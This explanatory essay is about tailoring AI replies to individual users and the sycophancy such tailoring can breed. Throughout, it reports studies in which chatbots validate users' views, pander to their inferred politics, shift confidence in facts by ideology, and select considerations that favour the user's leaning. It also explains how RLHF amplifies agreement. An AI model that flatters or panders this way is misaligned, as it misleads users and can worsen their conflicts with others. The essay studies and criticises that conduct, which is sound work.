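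The comparison between steering and choosing among ten models depends on how much links are worth. Links supplied 42% of the gain from steering, and the choice model rewards a link whether or not it works. If links were worth nothing, steering would win 61% of the time and choosing among ten models would win 64%.

All of these figures are predictions for simulated users, and nobody voted on the tailored replies. The 65% figure also depends on the selector already knowing the user's tastes. After learning from 40 comparisons, it would win 60% of the time. Fradkin and colleagues also treat every vote as independent, so they can't separate lasting differences between people from changes in one person's taste between votes. They assume the differences last. If some don't, tailoring is worth less than these figures suggest.

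### Personalization within bounds

One argument for tailoring is that a default also reflects somebody's taste. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, argue that ordinary preference training already implicitly personalizes models to a small group of paid raters and to the companies that write their instructions. They call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". Explicit personalization would give users more control over the model and would serve people whose tastes the raters don't share. Minorities have the most to gain. If the default is short, Tom gets shorter replies than he wants in every conversation, and giving him long ones wouldn't change the replies Ida gets.

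That last point applies to the length of a reply, but not to everything a user might want to tailor. Kirk and colleagues distinguish preference personalization, which includes length, formality and technical level, from value personalization, which adapts a model to the user's ideology. They warn that personalized models could reinforce users' biases, encourage dependence, and make assumptions about people based on the groups they belong to. If many people get answers that confirm what they already believe, society may become more polarized.

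Tailoring also affects privacy, since a system has to keep or infer information about the user. A chatbot can adapt to a person's political views even if the person never discloses them. *AI Pandering* tested chatbots in conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, using language models to play users with various political outlooks who never stated their ideology. The chatbots still adjusted how much they agreed with these users and which news sources they recommended.

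Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of control. National or international rules would set restrictions that nobody could switch off, the company providing the model could add its own restrictions and requirements, and users could adjust whatever remained. Tom's preference for detail belongs in the third tier. But the tiers don't settle how each party should use its control. For example, a provider would still have to decide whether users may ask for an assistant that always agrees with them.

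A more modest proposal is to delay the tailoring. Cen, a researcher on an MIT study of 16 million chatbot responses about elections, told Fortune (2025) that it could be better to answer a political question fairly generically at first and let the conversation shape what follows. Everyone would then start from the same point, and users could see the answer change in response to what they say.

### People choose agreement

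In the table for the ten users, a reply counts as good for Tom if he would choose it. That is reasonable for the length of a reply, but experiments with agreeable chatbots suggest it can be wrong for advice.

*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), an article in Korean, describes an experiment in which Braden Hall and William Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One chatbot validated the user's thinking, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default settings. People who talked to the validating chatbot enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they learned more and explained their thinking in greater depth. The third chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

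People still prefer agreement when they can compare the alternatives. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging assistant. Asked to pick one to continue with, 54.6% chose the agreeable one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) likewise found that 1,000 participants preferred assistants that shared their opinions and considered them more trustworthy.

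This preference can harm other people. Daniel (2026) reports in *AI affirms our own viewpoints and harms willingness to resolve conflict* that Myra Cheng, a doctoral student at Stanford, began studying sycophancy after undergraduates told her their peers were asking AI for relationship advice. According to Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, Cheng's team compared 11 models with people who answered the same requests for advice. People endorsed what the user had done 39% of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often. In an experiment with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people surer that they were right and less willing to apologize. Participants also trusted that model more and were more inclined to use it again.

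A user-conditioned reward model that predicted all these choices perfectly would learn to validate its users. It would satisfy all of them, in the sense used in the table, but leave some worse off.

### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how a slight preference for agreement among raters can become a strong habit in the trained model. They define sycophancy narrowly, as endorsing a false belief that the user's message reveals. Suppose the starting model endorses such a belief with probability $p$, and the reward model scores every endorsing reply $g$ higher than every correcting one. The best policy under the usual training objective then endorses it with probability $p'$, where

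$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{g/\beta}.$$

A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the starting model. If $p$ is 30% and $g$ is 0.5, endorsement rises to 41% when $\beta = 1$ and to 98% when $\beta = 0.1$. In practice, scores vary within each group of replies, so a few endorsing replies with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if correcting replies score higher on average.

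To see how often reward models favor agreement, researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then generated 64 replies endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it for each question. Public reward models gave the endorsing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made agreement more common, while on the rest it made agreement rarer. Training on preferences can therefore increase or reduce flattery, depending on what the raters rewarded.

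A reward model shared by all users can still have this problem. Its input includes the prompt, which often reveals what the user thinks, so it can score replies higher for agreeing with a user who calls climate change a hoax and also for agreeing with one who says the opposite. But personal reward models may make the problem worse. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who writes the prompt also judges the replies, because that person may share the mistake in the prompt. Personal reward models are usually trained on such judgments. Nobody seems to have tested the conjecture, but it would be fairly easy to test by having a second group of raters judge the same replies.

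Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the score of any reply that endorses a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to return endorsement to its original rate (0.5 in the example above). They prove that the corrected policy is closer to the one ordinary training would have produced than any other policy that is no more sycophantic than the starting model. They have not tested the correction in training. It requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a user's belief is only implied. The belief must also be known to be false, so the correction can't help with praise for a mediocre poem.

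A simpler remedy is to instruct the assistant not to merely agree with users. Lee reports a Georgia Tech simulation in which such an instruction led to 73.8% fewer replies that went along with a user's delusions. But users who enjoy agreement may not want the instruction, and a developer who optimizes for their choices will have a reason to remove it.

### Tailoring taste but not fact

An obvious compromise is to tailor only what is a matter of taste and to score correctness the same way for everyone.

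Results from Fradkin and colleagues suggest that this restriction is needed. They estimate that 16% of Arena users give no weight to accuracy, although errors by the AI judge may explain part of that figure. A selector that followed those users' tastes would ignore accuracy when choosing their replies. But almost all of the gain from adding a user's preferences to the prompt came from links, emoji, tables and length, and very little came from changes in accuracy. This suggests that a developer could give accuracy the same weight for everyone and keep most of the benefit.

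The compromise works well for Ida and Tom's original dispute about length, but it is less secure for advice, which can mislead without containing a false statement. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people discussed decisions with an ordinary chatbot, and 62% of the considerations it raised favored the option they were already leaning toward. The share was above half in 28 of the 30 decisions. Some of this may be innocent, since people may lean toward the option that has more in its favor. Still, a chatbot could select true considerations to suit each user and pass any check for false claims.

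The chatbots in *AI Pandering* expressed different degrees of confidence in identical facts depending on the user's apparent ideology. To be correct, an answer should not only be true sentence by sentence but also include any consideration that could change the user's decision, stated with the same confidence whatever the user hopes to hear. This limits how much the assistant can shorten a reply. Ida's short reply may leave out examples and background, but not the main argument against her plan.

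Developers could test this by asking the same question on behalf of two users with opposite views and comparing the claims in the replies. The wording, order and length could differ, but the claims should match. In the poem example, the assistant would fail if it told Ida "it's good" and Tom "it isn't", at least without further explanation. It could still tell Ida "you'll probably like it" and Tom "you probably won't", because those claims are about different people. Both can be true, and the assistant could tell either user both.

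This solution assumes that somebody else wrote the poem. If Ida wrote it, she doesn't need a prediction of whether she will like it. A personal reward model trained on her choices might well favor praise. Shapira and colleagues note that some researchers count praise beyond a work's merits as sycophancy. The assistant can adapt its manner to her, for example by starting with what works or going straight to the problems. It can also name the standard behind its verdict, perhaps by saying that the meter is steady for a first sonnet but an editor would probably cut the last two lines. If Tom's poem has the same strengths and faults, the assistant should tell him the same.

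### Keeping disagreement visible

Moral and political questions are hard to classify as matters of fact or matters of taste. An article from Stanford's Graduate School of Business describes a study in which researchers asked language models whether the United States should keep the death penalty. One answer, from an Alibaba model, supported abolition on the ground that execution allows no second chance. It didn't mention victims' families or possible deterrence, and users perceived it as left-leaning. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, says that people might agree on the basic facts but disagree about which values matter most. If so, correcting factual errors would not make the answer balanced.

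Tailoring answers on disputed questions to each user's views would hide the disagreement from the people who disagree. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) points out that a model can match a population's distribution of views perfectly while agreeing with every user. Suppose 60% of users favor a policy and 40% oppose it, and the assistant agrees with each of them. It supports the policy in 60% of conversations, as distributional pluralism requires, but no user hears an opposing view from it. A developer who looked only at the total would conclude that the assistant represented disagreement well.

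Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore propose judging how an assistant handles disagreement within a conversation, and describe three habits it needs. It should mark a view as partial when other reasonable views exist. It should point out when the user's opinion conflicts with those views or with the evidence. It should change its position only for a reason, such as new evidence or a good argument, not because the user insists. If Tom calls the poem sentimental and the assistant disagrees, it shouldn't give in because he repeats himself more firmly, but it might change its view if he points to a cliché in the third stanza.

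The last of these habits is hard to learn from comparisons of single replies. If the assistant's previous answer annoyed a user, they may well choose a next reply in which the assistant gives in. The habit is also hard to score because someone has to decide which reasons justify a change of position, and people with different values may disagree about that too, as Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge.

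An assistant can still give a verdict sometimes. A user who has to choose one of two poems for a funeral tomorrow needs a recommendation more than a survey of critical opinion. Xu and colleagues suggest courts as a model for decisions that can have only one outcome. Judges who can't agree issue a binding ruling by majority vote and publish the dissenting opinions with it. Similarly, the assistant could recommend the first poem and add that some mourners may find it too bleak.

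Developers' published rules similarly distinguish manner from substance. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public guidelines for its models, says that the factual content of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. When users request a critique of their work, it asks for constructive feedback instead of automatic praise. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to give balanced information on contested political questions and, by default, not to volunteer its own opinions on the most divisive ones. It also says that where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like the answer. Under either document, an assistant could shorten its comments on Ida's poem because she likes short replies, but it shouldn't avoid mentioning the weak ending because she would rather not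 hear about it.
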